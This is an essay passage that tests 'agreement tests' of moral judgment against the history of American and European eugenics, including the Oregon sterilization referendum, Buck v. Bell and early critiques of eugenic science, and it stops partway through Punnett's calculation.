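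The argument focuses especially on people who decide that an existing moral rule no longer applies. Such people are sometimes right, as they were about the rules against interracial marriage and lending money at interest. But eugenic propaganda convinced many Americans that compulsory sterilization was a duty. They would otherwise have thought it immoral, but they falsely believed that hereditary defects were spreading fast enough to threaten civilization. People who reject a moral rule can find it hard to tell whether the rule is pointless or important.

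Buchanan and Powell think that people generally judge such changes better once they have seen the consequences. They therefore recommend limited trials, such as legalizing a practice in a few places first. This advice suits the defenders, because following it means not relying on a dissenter's word alone. But Buchanan and Powell make an exception for some rules that do horrific harm, mainly benefit one group and have no decent justification that anyone can offer. In those cases, which would surely have included slavery, a dissenter may be justified in rejecting the rule before any trial.

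### How many of the rejected are foresighted

Whether an agreement test mainly rejects foresighted people depends on how many of them there are, and also on how often it rejects candidates of each kind. Suppose that F foresighted judges, M mistaken dissenters and N conventional judges take the test, and that it rejects them at rates a, b and c. The total number of people rejected is aF + bM + cN, and the foresighted share of that total is

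aF / (aF + bM + cN)

Suppose there are 1,000 candidates, 800 of them conventional judges and 200 dissenters. The test rejects 90% of dissenters, whether foresighted or mistaken, because the two groups have similar scores. It also rejects 5% of conventional judges, who might fail because they misread some items. It therefore rejects 180 dissenters and 40 conventional judges, 220 people in total, regardless of how many dissenters are foresighted.

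| Foresighted among the 200 dissenters | Foresighted judges rejected | Mistaken dissenters rejected | Conventional judges rejected | Foresighted share of everyone rejected | Share of foresighted judges rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 162 | 40 | 8% | 90% |
| 100 | 90 | 90 | 40 | 41% | 90% |
| 150 | 135 | 45 | 40 | 61% | 90% |

The foresighted become a majority of everyone rejected when about 122 of the 200 dissenters (61%) are foresighted. A bare majority of dissenters isn't enough, because the foresighted have to outnumber the rejected conventional judges and mistaken dissenters combined.

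If dissenters are rare, the share of rejected candidates who are foresighted may never reach one half. Suppose only 50 of the 1,000 candidates are dissenters, and all 50 are foresighted. On average, the test rejects 45 of them and about 47.5 of the 950 conventional judges. Fewer than half of those rejected are foresighted, even though nobody who disagreed with the panel was mistaken. So a share below one half doesn't show that most dissenters are wrong.

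Estimating F requires historical counts of how often dissenters have been right. The arguments from survivorship bias and random dissent suggest that F is lower than people would expect from the fame of the abolitionists, but they don't establish its value.

### Two meanings of "mainly penalizes the foresighted"

When critics say that agreement tests mainly penalize the foresighted, they could mean either that most of the people rejected are foresighted or that most foresighted people are rejected. Only the second is true in the example with 20 foresighted dissenters, where 90% of the foresighted people are rejected but make up only 8% of all the people rejected.

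A test can also pass most foresighted judges even when most of the people it rejects are foresighted. Suppose a lenient test rejects 10% of dissenters and no conventional judges, and that 150 of the 200 dissenters are foresighted. It rejects 15 foresighted judges and 5 mistaken dissenters. Foresighted judges then make up three quarters of the people rejected, although 90% of them pass.

Each forgotten reformer whom historians rediscover and find to have been mistaken is a reason to think that rejected moral dissenters include more mistaken people for every foresighted one. If historians find enough of these reformers, critics will have to give up the claim that most rejected dissenters were ahead of their time.

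But failed vanguards are no evidence about whether most foresighted people are rejected. That depends only on a, the rate at which the test rejects them, and the number of mistaken dissenters, M, doesn't affect a. The test in the table rejects 90% of foresighted judges whether there are 50 mistaken dissenters or 180. Similarly, if the residents of the apartment building set their pass mark at twenty, they turn Daniel away whether there is one applicant like Helen or fifty.

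To answer this complaint, defenders have to change the test. Suppose they find items that foresighted judges usually answer as the panel does and mistaken dissenters usually don't. Suppose also that the test then rejects 50% of the foresighted judges but still rejects 90% of the mistaken dissenters. With 100 foresighted judges, 100 mistaken dissenters and the same 800 conventional judges, it would reject 50, 90 and 40 of them respectively. The foresighted share of everyone rejected would fall from 41% to 28%, and the proportion of foresighted judges who pass would rise from 10% to 50%.

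## Was eugenics a vanguard view or the consensus of its time?

Eugenics supports the case for agreement tests only if eugenicists departed from the consensus of their time. If most people agreed with them, it is an example of a mistaken majority. Which is true depends on the year and on whose opinion counts. Voters, legislators, judges and scientists took up eugenics at different times, and some scientists were abandoning it while public support was still growing.

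### The reformers

Galton had few followers when he coined the word "eugenics" in 1883. The economist Thomas Leonard writes in *Mistaking Eugenics for Social Darwinism* that people had largely ignored Galton's first writings on the subject for a generation. Leonard thinks eugenics became important only near the end of Galton's life, when governments had grown large enough to put it into practice. By 1911 the economist James Field, who surveyed the movement for the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, ranked it among the more promising uses of science in social reform.

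Many of its new supporters were progressives, the American reformers who campaigned in those years for safer workplaces, shorter hours and minimum wages. Irving Fisher, a Yale economist, helped found the American Eugenics Society and was president of the American Association for Labor Legislation, which lobbied for such laws. Progressive economists linked the two causes, arguing that the state could help the deserving poor only if it removed the people they called "unemployable" from the labour market. This group included black people, immigrants and anyone they considered defective in mind or character.

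In Britain, eugenics attracted leading members of the Fabian Society, which wanted to bring in socialism gradually. They included the playwright George Bernard Shaw and the social reformer Sidney Webb. In 1907 Webb warned that a quarter of the country's parents were producing half of its next generation. He expected either "national deterioration" or a country "gradually falling to the Irish and the Jews".

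Some feminists joined the eugenics movement too, although part of it was hostile to their aims. The legal scholar Herbert Hovenkamp notes in *The Progressives* (Arizona Law Review, 2017) that many eugenicists opposed birth control and higher education for women because they feared that upper-class women would have fewer children. Margaret Sanger, who led the American campaign for birth control, shared their worry about who was having children but concluded that poor women should have birth control as well.

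The black sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois rejected the white supremacy that many eugenicists preached. But according to American Heritage's *American Eugenics, an Inspiration to Hitler* (2026), he accepted that the "fit" members of each race should have more children. He told black Americans that quality mattered as well as numbers.

Scientists gave eugenics much of its authority. Hovenkamp counts the presidents of Stanford and the University of Michigan among its supporters, and says that nearly 400 American colleges and universities taught it. He argues that it was not a pseudoscience at the time, because the scientific mainstream accepted it. Leonard cites the historians Diane Paul and Hamish Spencer, who found that Thomas Hunt Morgan was the only Mendelian geneticist before the 1930s to reject the idea that bad heredity caused socially undesirable traits. Anthropologists were more doubtful,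 and the most prominent of them, Franz Boas, criticized eugenics sharply.

Conservatives supported eugenics as well, and Leonard calls it "the broadest of churches". Madison Grant, who wrote *The Passing of the Great Race*, was a reactionary. Calvin Coolidge, soon to be president, warned in 1921 that mixing "Nordics" with other races led to deterioration on both sides.

The length of this list is a little misleading, because people could support eugenics without wanting the state to sterilize anyone. Du Bois's remarks about quality, for example, were far milder than Indiana's sterilization law. The word also covered the breeding of crops and livestock. Hovenkamp found that only about a third of the articles in the early issues of *Biometrika*, a journal that Galton and his associates founded, were about humans, and most of those dealt with technical matters such as the correlation between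 hair colour and eye colour. Compulsory sterilization is therefore the better question to put to a panel, since people had to be for it or against it.

### Whether progressives invented these views or inherited them

Leonard and Hovenkamp disagree about what the reformers' support for eugenics says about reformers.

Leonard thinks the same beliefs drew progressives to eugenics and to labour laws. They believed that statistics could reveal the causes of social problems, that society could legitimately control its members for the common good, and that only experts could manage public affairs well. Fisher wrote in 1907 that the world consists of the educated and the ignorant, and that progress requires the educated to "dominate" the others. Someone with these beliefs would think it backward to leave either factories or human reproduction unregulated.

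Hovenkamp replies that the progressives inherited these views from the people who taught them. Racism was respectable among educated people long before the 1890s. David Hume and Thomas Jefferson both wrote that black people were inferior. Opponents of the progressives held similar views and often acted on them. Southern states passed the racial zoning laws, and the harshest immigration limits came in the 1920s under Presidents Harding and Coolidge, whom Hovenkamp considers anti-progressive. He credits progressives, including Boas and John B. Watson, with ending scientific racism. Watson, the founder of behavioural psychology, thought that genes had almost nothing to do with character or intelligence.

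Both sides of the dispute agree that eugenics had supporters of every political kind. They differ mainly on why progressives were among them. Hovenkamp's account fits the belief that some races and families are inferior, which plainly predates the progressives. It fits compulsory sterilization less well, because no government had such a law before 1907, so nobody could have inherited it as a policy. Hovenkamp also concedes that racism does more harm when racists believe in an active state.

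Leonard attributes support for eugenics to faith in government by experts, but this can't explain why conservatives who distrusted nearly all other regulation made an exception for eugenics. Hovenkamp finds the breadth of their support remarkable, given how suspicious they usually were of laws that limited individual rights. He argues that they saw some people as a permanent burden on society and wanted to reduce the cost.

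Hovenkamp adds that progressives tended to follow prevailing science and to change their politics when scientists changed their minds. He offers this partly in their defence, since it helped them abandon eugenics later, but it also fits Leonard's account. On either account, the reformers who campaigned for sterilization were ahead of voters because they shared a view that was quite conventional among geneticists.

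### Oregon

Oregon is the best place to see the difference between these panels, because its voters decided on a sterilization law directly.

Bethenia Owens-Adair was one of the first women to practise medicine in Oregon, and she campaigned for women's suffrage and temperance. In a 1904 letter to the *Oregonian* newspaper, quoted in the University of Vermont's *Oregon*, she proposed using surgery to deal with the state's "vicious criminal and insane classes". From 1905 she was regularly at the legislature, and by 1907 she was writing sterilization bills herself, the first of which failed.

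Owens-Adair's second bill passed both houses by large margins in 1909, but Governor George Chamberlain vetoed it. He wrote to her that it had too few safeguards for people who were mentally sound and would make it too easy for the heads of institutions to abuse their power, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *Oregon State Board of Eugenics*. After another attempt failed in 1911, she toured Oregon and Washington to win over the public.

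In January 1913 a new sterilization bill came before the Oregon legislature. Josh Freeman recounts in *Oregon Anti-Sterilization League* that a priest, a judge and a doctor were among the prominent citizens who went to the state senate to protest. They objected that the bill was badly worded and that officials could use it regardless of medical, religious or legal advice. The legislature passed it anyway, and Governor Oswald West signed it on February 18.

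That month seven men and two women met at a branch library in Portland and formed the Anti-Sterilization League. Oregon law let opponents of a new act force a public vote on it by collecting enough signatures, and this act required 6,300. Lora C. Little, the League's vice-president, took charge of the campaign. Ballotpedia's *Oregon Measure Nos. 304-305, Sterilization of Criminals Referendum (1913)* reproduces the ballot title, which named her as having referred the act to the voters and described the act as letting the State Board of Health order operations on "habitual criminals, moral degenerates and sexual perverts" in state institutions.

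Little and her allies made two main arguments against the act. They said it gave officials too much power over helpless people, since only two people had to agree before a surgeon could operate. They also said nobody had shown that sterilizing criminals would do any good. Little pointed out that Virginia and Australia had both received large numbers of convicts and become respectable societies.

The *Oregonian* supported the act and dismissed its opponents as "panicky, superstitious individuals", according to Finn J. D. John's *Activist stopped state plan to forcibly sterilize people* (2018). But some progressives sided with Little. One of the most outspoken was C. E. S. Wood, a well-known Portland lawyer whom many of the act's supporters must have expected to back it.

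On November 4, 1913, Oregonians rejected the sterilization act by 53,319 votes to 41,767, or 56% to 44%. Women had won the vote in the state a year earlier, so Owens-Adair, who had campaigned for suffrage, had helped enlarge the electorate that rejected the act. The totals don't show how women voted.

Little is a complicated heroine. She had turned against mainstream medicine when her young son died of diphtheria about a year after his smallpox vaccination, which she believed had killed him. She published a magazine and a book against vaccination, ran a health school in Portland, and taught that right eating and right living would prevent illness.

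Compulsory vaccination was always her main target, and she saw compulsory sterilization as the same kind of wrong because in both cases doctors and reformers were taking control of other people's bodies. She wrote in a local paper that "a bull in a china shop is a gentle, constructive creature" compared with pious people who want to clean up the world. In 1916 she backed a ballot measure against compulsory vaccination, which failed by 374 votes. She then left Oregon to work for a national group with similar aims.

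Owens-Adair tried again in 1917 with a bill that addressed the main complaints. It created a State Board of Eugenics to hold hearings on each case. The legislature passed the bill and the governor signed it. The League tried to force another referendum but failed, partly because Little had gone and the First World War had distracted the public.

A county court struck down the 1917 law in 1921, after the state had sterilized 127 people. The legislature replaced it in 1923 with a similar law that also applied to people outside institutions. Oregon was unusually severe towards gay men, and its surgeons often castrated men when a vasectomy would have sterilized them just as well. The state eventually sterilized more than 2,600 people and did not repeal its law until 1983.

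In 1913 Owens-Adair, an educated reformer, held a true vanguard position. She wanted sterilization, as did most of Oregon's legislature and the leading newspaper, but most voters did not. A test that scored moral views by their agreement with Oregon's voters would have correctly marked hers down.

But the result is weaker evidence of the voters' wisdom than it looks. Forty-four per cent voted for the act, and some who voted against it probably agreed with Chamberlain that it only needed better safeguards. Nobody knows how they would have voted on the 1917 law. Oregon may also have been unusual. Harry Laughlin, who drafted a model sterilization law, wrote in 1922 that it was the only state where opponents had organized. Voters in other states seldom heard the case against sterilization from anyone like Little.

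Owens-Adair and Little also show that being right about one unpopular position is weak evidence of being right about another. By present standards, Owens-Adair was right about women's suffrage but wrong about sterilization, while Little was right about sterilization but wrong about vaccines.

### Other early resistance

Pennsylvania's governor had refused before Chamberlain did. In 1905, two years before Indiana's law, the legislature passed a bill to sterilize "idiots" in state institutions, and the governor vetoed it as cruel, according to the Catholic campaign group Human Life International.

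Judges were harder to persuade than legislators. Hovenkamp lists seven rulings on sterilization from 1912 to 1921, and only one, by the Supreme Court of Washington, upheld it. Courts in New Jersey, Michigan and New York found that their states' laws violated the right to equal protection. A federal judge in Nevada held that vasectomy was mutilation and therefore cruel and unusual punishment. Indiana's supreme court objected that a prisoner could not cross-examine the experts who recommended the operation.

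These rulings made some officials cautious. In 1921 the head of a Virginia institution asked its lawyer, Aubrey Strode, to draft a sterilization bill. Strode reported that courts had ruled against every challenged sterilization law he could find. His clients dropped the idea for two years, as the journalist Adam Cohen describes in *Imbeciles*, a history of the *Buck v. Bell* case. When they came back, Strode wrote a narrower bill than the model he had received and advised them to sterilize nobody until the Supreme Court had ruled on it.

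Much of this resistance concerned procedure. Chamberlain wanted safeguards, the Indiana judges wanted cross-examination, and the protesters in Oregon's senate wanted better drafting. Eugenicists could meet such objections by adding hearings, boards and appeals, which is how they won in Oregon in 1917 and in Virginia in 1924. Fewer opponents thought the state had no right to sterilize anyone, and many of those who did had reasons that progressives found unappealing.

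In Britain the best-known opponents were the Liberal member of parliament Josiah Wedgwood and the writer G. K. Chesterton. Wedgwood opposed the Mental Deficiency Bill of 1913, which let officials confine people they classed as feeble-minded, in the name of individual liberty. He proposed a long series of amendments, but only three members voted against the bill. Chesterton argued in *Eugenics and Other Evils* (1922) that the term "feeble-minded" was so vague that the authorities could apply it to almost any inconvenient poor person. Britain never legalized eugenic sterilization. Parliament rejected a bill for voluntary sterilization in 1931, and the government did not act when an official committee recommended it in 1934.

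Wedgwood and Chesterton were in the minority in opposing confinement, and lost heavily, but not in opposing compulsory sterilization, which Parliament never adopted. The British consensus of 1913 therefore accepted confinement, which later opinion rejected, but stopped short of the compulsory sterilization that Indiana had legalized.

The Catholic Church was the most effective opponent of eugenics. Leonard observes that eugenic ideas were common in nearly all the non-Catholic countries of the West. Cohen reports that in the United States, priests, nuns and lay Catholics came to state capitols in large numbers whenever legislators considered a sterilization bill. They helped defeat one bill in New Jersey, where about 26% of the population was Catholic, and four in a row in Colorado, where only about 12% was.

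In December 1930 Pope Pius XI condemned compulsory eugenic sterilization in *Casti Connubii*, an encyclical on marriage. He held that the state has no direct power over the bodies of people who have committed no crime. The argument was old in Catholic thought. A pamphlet from The Evangelization Station, a Catholic publisher, quotes the principle that no human court may punish an innocent person by mutilation.

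Most people today could accept this argument against maiming the innocent. But Catholics also objected to sterilization because it interfered with natural procreation, and the same encyclical condemned contraception for that reason, a conclusion most educated people in Western countries now reject. Catholics were not unanimous about sterilization, and Hovenkamp cites a Catholic defence of it from 1928.

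The people who were right to oppose sterilization were seldom a vanguard. They included a bishop-led church, an anti-vaccine campaigner, a governor worried about paperwork and a writer who disliked most modern reforms. A foresighted judge on this question was at least as likely to be someone reformers considered behind the times as to be the kind of reformer that critics of agreement tests usually imagine, such as Condorcet.

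### *Buck v. Bell*

Virginia tested its 1924 sterilization law on Carrie Buck, an eighteen-year-old in a state institution. Officials had labelled her "feeble-minded" despite her ordinary school record, and said the same of her mother and baby daughter. The law let the state sterilize such people for their own health and the welfare of society, "under careful safeguard", in the court's words. Popenoe's *The Progress of Eugenical Sterilization* reprints part of the court's opinion.

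Buck's case reached the U.S. Supreme Court in 1927. Her lawyer argued that the operation itself, rather than the hearing she had received, denied her due process and equal protection under the Fourteenth Amendment. The court rejected this argument eight to one.

Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, who wrote the opinion, argued that since the country may ask its best citizens to die in war, it can ask a lesser sacrifice of people who "sap the strength of the State". He also thought the principle behind compulsory vaccination was "broad enough to cover cutting the Fallopian tubes", and he concluded that "three generations of imbeciles are enough".

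Holmes and Little thus agreed that compulsory vaccination and compulsory sterilization were either both justified or both unjustified, though Holmes accepted them and Little rejected them. Most people today accept compulsory vaccination but reject compulsory sterilization, because vaccination protects others from a fast-spreading disease and leaves people able to have children.

Soon after the ruling, Holmes remarked that he felt he was getting close to "the first principle of real reform", according to American Heritage. The remark suggests that he approved of Virginia's law. His vote alone might show only that he deferred to the legislature, because he often refused to overturn laws he disliked.

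The other votes matter more to the dispute between Leonard and Hovenkamp. Louis Brandeis, the leading progressive on the court, voted with Holmes, and so did the conservative chief justice, William Howard Taft. Three of the four justices who regularly voted to strike down minimum-wage laws and other progressive measures also approved Buck's sterilization. One of them, James McReynolds, had written four years earlier that the Constitution protects the freedom to marry and bring up children. The fourth, Pierce Butler, was the only dissenter. Hovenkamp thinks Butler very likely dissented because he was a Catholic.

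These votes are good evidence that elite support for sterilization had crossed party lines by 1927, but weaker evidence about who created the policy, because judges can uphold laws they didn't campaign for.

American courts became more favourable to sterilization laws during the 1920s. By 1921, most rulings had gone against the laws. In 1927 the US Supreme Court voted eight to one to uphold one, although some state courts still imposed limits. In 1929 Utah's supreme court blocked the sterilization of a prisoner because the state had not shown that his children would probably inherit his supposed defects. In 1933 North Carolina's supreme court struck down a law that gave people neither notice nor a hearing.

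### How the view became ordinary

After the ruling, legislators had little reason to fear the courts. Nine states passed sterilization laws in 1929 and five more in 1931, in some cases replacing or extending older laws. By then 28 of the 48 states had one, according to Cohen. Officials sterilized 322 people in institutions in 1925 and 2,362 in 1928 and 1929 combined, more than three times the earlier annual rate. Mississippi's bill passed with little opposition in 1928, after the new governor complained in his inaugural address about what the "feeble-minded" cost the taxpayer.

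Some resistance continued. Kentucky's legislature voted down a eugenics bill after one member joked that if such a law had been passed earlier, there would be fewer fools in the chamber. But opponents were now on the defensive, arguing against a position the Supreme Court had upheld.

Schoolchildren had been learning the idea for years. *A Civic Biology* (1914), George William Hunter's popular high-school textbook, described families in which crime and feeble-mindedness supposedly ran for generations. Hunter compared them to parasites and recommended separating them by sex in institutions and preventing them from marrying. In 1925 John Scopes was accused of teaching evolution from this book in Tennessee, and his trial was about the descent of man, not Hunter's eugenics. A teenager who read the book in 1914 would have been in their late thirties by 1937.

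Newspapers treated the matter as settled. The Des Moines Register (1938) wrote that because of Carrie Buck, "weak-minded children have been pruned from family trees all over the land". It added that nobody could still doubt a state's right to sterilize criminals and the mentally incompetent.

The best evidence of public opinion is a poll *Fortune* magazine published in 1937. About two thirds of respondents approved of sterilizing "mental defectives", and 63% approved of sterilizing criminals. Only 15% opposed both.

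The 44% support in Oregon and the 66% in *Fortune*'s poll 24 years later are not really comparable, so they don't establish that support rose. *Fortune* asked a national sample about a general idea, while Oregon's voters decided on a particular act after months of argument about its defects. People often like a policy in principle and dislike the bill that would carry it out. The poll does show that most Americans in 1937 did not find compulsory sterilization shocking.

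Opinion in Oregon itself seems to have softened by 1935, when an exhibition called "Eugenics in New Germany" came to Salem and Portland and used charts of heredity to promote sterilization. Its promoters said that nearly 50,000 people saw it, about one Oregonian in twenty, and according to the University of Vermont, Salem's newspapers gave it good reviews. Visitors did not necessarily agree with what they saw, and the promoters had a reason to exaggerate attendance, but nobody seems to have organized a new league.

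Other democracies followed the American example. Denmark passed a law for voluntary sterilization in 1929 and added compulsion for "mental defectives" in 1934. Sweden and Norway passed sterilization laws in 1934, Finland in 1935 and Iceland in 1938. The Scandinavian laws were part of a larger programme of reform, and Leonard quotes the historian Daniel Kevles, who connects them with the scientific planning of the new welfare states. Some of the educated reformers behind the eugenic laws in these countries were later admired for their work on pensions and public health services.

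Germany's sterilization law of July 1933 went furthest. The Nazi government set up hereditary health courts to decide whom to sterilize, on grounds that included feeble-mindedness, epilepsy and alcoholism. *German Eugenics in Practice* (1936) cites a German legal journal's figure of about 56,000 people sterilized in the first twelve months. The courts eventually ordered about 375,000 sterilizations.

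Germany's eugenics law is almost no evidence of consensus, because a dictatorship's laws reveal little about what its citizens would have chosen. Foreign reactions to the law are better evidence. Marie Kopp, who went to study the programme for an American committee on maternal health, reported that the courts worked "in entire fairness". Laughlin's office boasted that the German statute read almost like his own model. The Nazi programme led some American supporters of eugenics to reconsider, but as late as 1942 a New Jersey legislator introduced a bill based on the German law.

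That same year the U.S. Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that let the state sterilize people convicted three times of certain crimes. The justices objected that the law treated similar crimes differently, and they left *Buck v. Bell* standing.

Some scientists were turning against sterilization even as the public and the legislatures moved towards it. Raymond Pearl, a biologist at Johns Hopkins and once an active eugenicist, attacked the movement's science in the autumn of 1927, a few months after the ruling. In the mid-1930s a committee of the American Neurological Association studied the inheritance of mental disease and condemned most of the existing laws, as Time's *Sterilization Flayed* reported.

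Hovenkamp thinks eugenics followed much the same course as laissez-faire economics, which American courts adopted just as economists were giving it up. Lawmakers and judges learned the science in their youth and made it law after researchers had begun to doubt it. A legislator who relied on experts in 1931 could claim to be following science, as a reformer could in 1910, but the legislator's science was about twenty years out of date.

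### Scoring a supporter and an opponent

An agreement test would have given a judge a point for each panel whose majority verdict the judge agreed with. It could have compared two judges who differed only on compulsory sterilization, one who always supported it and one who always opposed it.

| Panel | 1913 | 1937 | Today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters | Against (56% in Oregon) | For (about two thirds in a national poll) | Against |
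| Legislators | For (Oregon) | For (laws in more than half the states) | Against |
| Scientists and doctors | For | Divided | Against |
| Supporter's points | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Opponent's points | 1 | 0 | 3 |

Some of these entries rest on better evidence than others. The strongest evidence for doctors in 1913 is a survey of medical journals, which found that every article on eugenic sterilization between 1899 and 1912 endorsed it. Cohen cites the survey in a passage of *Imbeciles* that appears in the Women's Liberation Front's *Eugenics Then and Now* (2020). But the doctors who chose to write about sterilization probably favored it more than other doctors did. Nearly all geneticists of the time believed that bad heredity caused social problems, but that is not quite the same as supporting compulsory sterilization. The verdict on legislators might change if they had to come from the whole country,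 since most states had no sterilization law in 1913.

The "divided" entry for scientists in 1937 is also a judgment, based on prominent critics and one committee rather than a count of opinions. No poll is needed for the column for today, because educated opinion in all three groups is now that the old programmes were a disgrace.

With those cautions, the table shows that which of the two judges is favoured depends on the date and on the panel the tester chooses, even though the judges' answers stay the same. In 1913 a panel of voters would have favoured the opponent, and a panel of doctors would have favoured the supporter. By 1937 no panel in the table clearly favoured the opponent.

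Defenders of agreement tests can reply that they want to use only settled cases, and that sterilization was not one, since a majority of 56% or 66% is far from unanimity. This is a fair point about voters, but omitting the question would not have screened out supporters of sterilization. A judge who shared the panel's views on theft, murder and cruelty would have passed as having sound moral judgment and gone on to recommend sterilization.

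The reply fails altogether for the panel testers would most likely have trusted on a medical question, the medical writers of 1912. If the journals are a guide, these writers were as close to unanimous as any panel is likely to be, and they would have considered compulsory sterilization a settled case.

If they had set a test of twenty such cases, including sterilization and compulsory vaccination, with a pass mark of nineteen, Holmes would have agreed with them on those two. Little would have disagreed on both and failed, even if she had agreed with them about everything else. Her opposition to sterilization was foresighted and her opposition to compulsory vaccination was a mistake, but the examiners would probably have taken each as confirmation that she was wrong about the other.

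Eugenics therefore counts against trusting either moral vanguards or consensus, a position that neither side takes in the dispute over agreement tests. Defenders of the tests are right that it counts against vanguards, because reformers led the movement and Oregon's voters rejected eugenics before most of the educated people around them did. But at its height, eugenics had the support of the Supreme Court, more than half the state legislatures and most of the public, so its believers would have passed an agreement test.

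So defenders who use eugenics as a warning about dissenters have to say which panel would have rejected it in 1930. A panel of American Catholic bishops would have, but few testers outside the Church would have chosen them, and they would also have failed anyone who approved of contraception.

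## Did eugenics fail on its facts or on its values?

A panel drawn in 1930 would have approved of sterilization partly because its members held false beliefs about heredity. If those beliefs explain the whole disaster, eugenics was a factual error with moral consequences, and the reformers who supported it may have had ordinary values. If compulsory sterilization would have been wrong even with the right facts, eugenics was a mistaken moral position. The difference matters for agreement tests because they check a judge's moral verdicts but not the judge's beliefs about heredity.

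### Buchanan's explanation

In *Institutions, beliefs and ethics* (2007), Allen Buchanan argues that ethicists usually draw the wrong lesson from coercive negative eugenics. Their lesson, which he sums up as "More Kant, less Bentham!", is that eugenicists went wrong by abandoning individual rights and counting only the benefit to society.

Buchanan replies that eugenicists could believe in rights and still favour sterilization. He describes three ways in which they justified it:

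- Emergency: individual rights must give way in a catastrophe, and hereditary decline was a catastrophe.
- Self-defence: a society may use force against people who threaten its survival, even before they have done any harm.
- Moral status: people have rights, but the "unfit" were not people in the full sense.

Each of these depends on a belief about the world. Someone who accepts that a catastrophe overrides rights will sterilize people only if he also thinks there is one. Buchanan adds that false beliefs can disable a person's virtues as well as lead him to misapply his principles, since a kind man may feel no sympathy for people he has learned to think of as less than human.

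Most people could not check such beliefs for themselves and relied on scientists, doctors and officials, many of whom did not deserve their trust. Buchanan therefore wants ethicists to study how institutions spread the beliefs that people use in moral reasoning, a subject he calls social moral epistemology. He argues in *Philosophy and public policy* (2009) that sound moral principles alone give people little protection against the worst kinds of wrongdoing.

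Several philosophers criticized the 2007 paper in the University at Buffalo's online discussion *Institutions, Beliefs and Ethics* (2020). Phil Reed thought the appeal to an emergency was a utilitarian argument after all, because it puts the good of society above the rights of the person being operated on. He also suspected that people who saw a catastrophe so readily had never taken those rights seriously. He complained that Buchanan had produced only one quotation for the appeal to self-defence, and that it was ambiguous.

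Other writing of the period supports Buchanan on that last point. In *Feeble-mindedness*, a review of a book by the psychologist Henry Goddard, the editor of the *Journal of Heredity* warned that the condition "threatens to lower the intellectual level of the whole race". He or she added that feeble-minded people could not be expected to prevent this voluntarily, so society had to protect itself. Such passages show that eugenicists used this argument, but they don't show that eugenicists would have dropped sterilization if shown there was no threat.

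Stephen Kershnar, another participant, saw no evidence that Buchanan's remedy would have worked. Someone would have to decide which research needs extra scrutiny, and that decision would be political too. Buchanan might pick research on race and intelligence, and his opponents might pick arguments for socialism.

A further objection was that people can hardly be blamed for believing a claim that the best science of their day had not clearly refuted. Buchanan has since argued, in *Responsibility for Ideological Beliefs* (2025), that people can be blameworthy for such beliefs, and organizations for creating conditions in which the beliefs spread. How far this applies to eugenicists depends on what scientists knew at the time.

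### What eugenicists believed about heredity

The central claim was that "feeble-mindedness" was a recessive trait. People inherit two copies of most genes, one from each parent, and a recessive trait appears only when both copies are the variant that causes it. A person with one such copy is a carrier, who seems normal but can pass the variant on. In 1910 Goddard published family trees that seemed to fit this pattern, and in 1912 he published a popular book about a New Jersey family he called the Kallikaks.

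Even other eugenicists objected to the method. In 1913 David Heron, who worked in Karl Pearson's laboratory in London, attacked the American research as careless and biased towards one theory. Allen (2011) explains in *Eugenics and Modern Biology* that if two apparently normal parents had a feeble-minded child, researchers assumed that both were carriers. They then searched the family's history for relatives they could call feeble-minded, often from very thin descriptions, which let them make almost any family fit the theory.

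Nobody had a clear definition of feeble-mindedness either. In his 1925 book *Evolution and Genetics*, the geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan objected to the claim that a single gene caused it when nobody could say where the condition began and ended. Charles Davenport, who directed the Eugenics Record Office in New York State, made similar claims about stranger traits. In 1919 he described love of the sea as a recessive trait in the families of naval officers. He had earlier drawn up family trees for pellagra, a disease caused by poor diet.

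Much of the evidence was gossip. Anna Wendt Finlayson, one of the Office's fieldworkers, studied the Dacks, an Irish-American family. She described William Dack, who had died almost fifty years before, as "a peculiar, silly old fellow" who drank and stole sheep, based on the memories of a few old neighbours. Researchers drew charts and inferred genes from such descriptions. Morgan pointed out that families share living conditions as well as heredity, so even an accurate chart could not have separated their effects.

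Eugenicists supported their warnings of national decline partly with figures about immigrants. Harry Laughlin told Congress that southern and eastern Europeans were overrepresented in American prisons. Joseph Gilman, who taught at a business school in Pittsburgh, found in 1924 that Laughlin had compared the prison population of 1921 with the census of 1910. This made groups that had grown since 1910 look smaller, and therefore more criminal, than they were. Laughlin had also ignored that most prisoners are young men, as many immigrants were.

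On army intelligence tests, the immigrants who had lived longest in the United States scored best, and the psychologist Carl Brigham concluded from this that the quality of immigrants was falling. The journalist Walter Lippmann found that scores followed years of schooling more closely.

So critics had published serious objections to all three claims by the mid-1920s, before the Supreme Court upheld sterilization. A careful reader could have found these objections, but a legislator who asked the best-known experts might easily have missed them.

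### Carrie Buck's diagnosis

The case that went to the Supreme Court depended on showing that Carrie Buck, her mother Emma and her baby Vivian had a hereditary defect, but the evidence was poor for all three.

In a deposition partly reprinted by The New Atlantis (2013), Laughlin described a "line of baneful heredity" on the mother's side as "conclusive and unbroken". This rested partly on a belief that the Bucks and Harlows in the institution came from the same stock, because they descended from families of those names in one Virginia county. The deposition also recorded that Carrie had attended school for five years and reached the sixth grade, about as far as five years would normally take a child. It mentioned her "moral delinquencies", which had led to a child outside marriage.

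Local witnesses knew little. In DocsTeach's *Testimony of Eula Wood*, a teacher who had taught Carrie's half-sister for six weeks admitted she knew "very little about her". Another teacher called a boy named George "a dull child, but a normal child" in DocsTeach's *Testimony of Virginia Landis*.

Vivian was about six months old when the eugenics researcher Arthur Estabrook tested her. A photograph in *Constitutional Faces* (Blackman, 2014) seems to show Carrie's foster mother holding a coin in front of the baby, who looks past it. Estabrook told the court that, judging from her reactions, he "decided she was below the average." Before she died at eight, Vivian earned mostly Bs in first grade, with an A for conduct, and made the honor roll.

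The legal historian Paul Lombardo concludes that none of the three was an "imbecile", and that Carrie's own lawyer colluded with the other side by deliberately not examining the facts. If an honest lawyer had called her schoolteachers to testify, the state's case might have collapsed. This is strong evidence that false beliefs harmed Carrie Buck, but it shows only that the law was applied to the wrong person. Someone could accept all of it and still want the state to sterilize people who did fit the label.

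### Punnett's calculation and Fisher's reply

Even if Goddard had been right about the gene, sterilization would have worked slowly. In 1917 the Cambridge geneticist Reginald Punnett calculated how slowly, with advice from the mathematician G. H. Hardy.

Let *q* be the share of all copies of the gene that are the recessive variant. If people choose partners without regard to the trait, a child's chance of getting two such copies is *q* × *q*. So if the trait affects 1 person in 100, *q* is 0.1. Carriers, who have one copy, make up 2*q*(1 − *q*) of the population, or 18%, which is eighteen carriers for every person with the trait.

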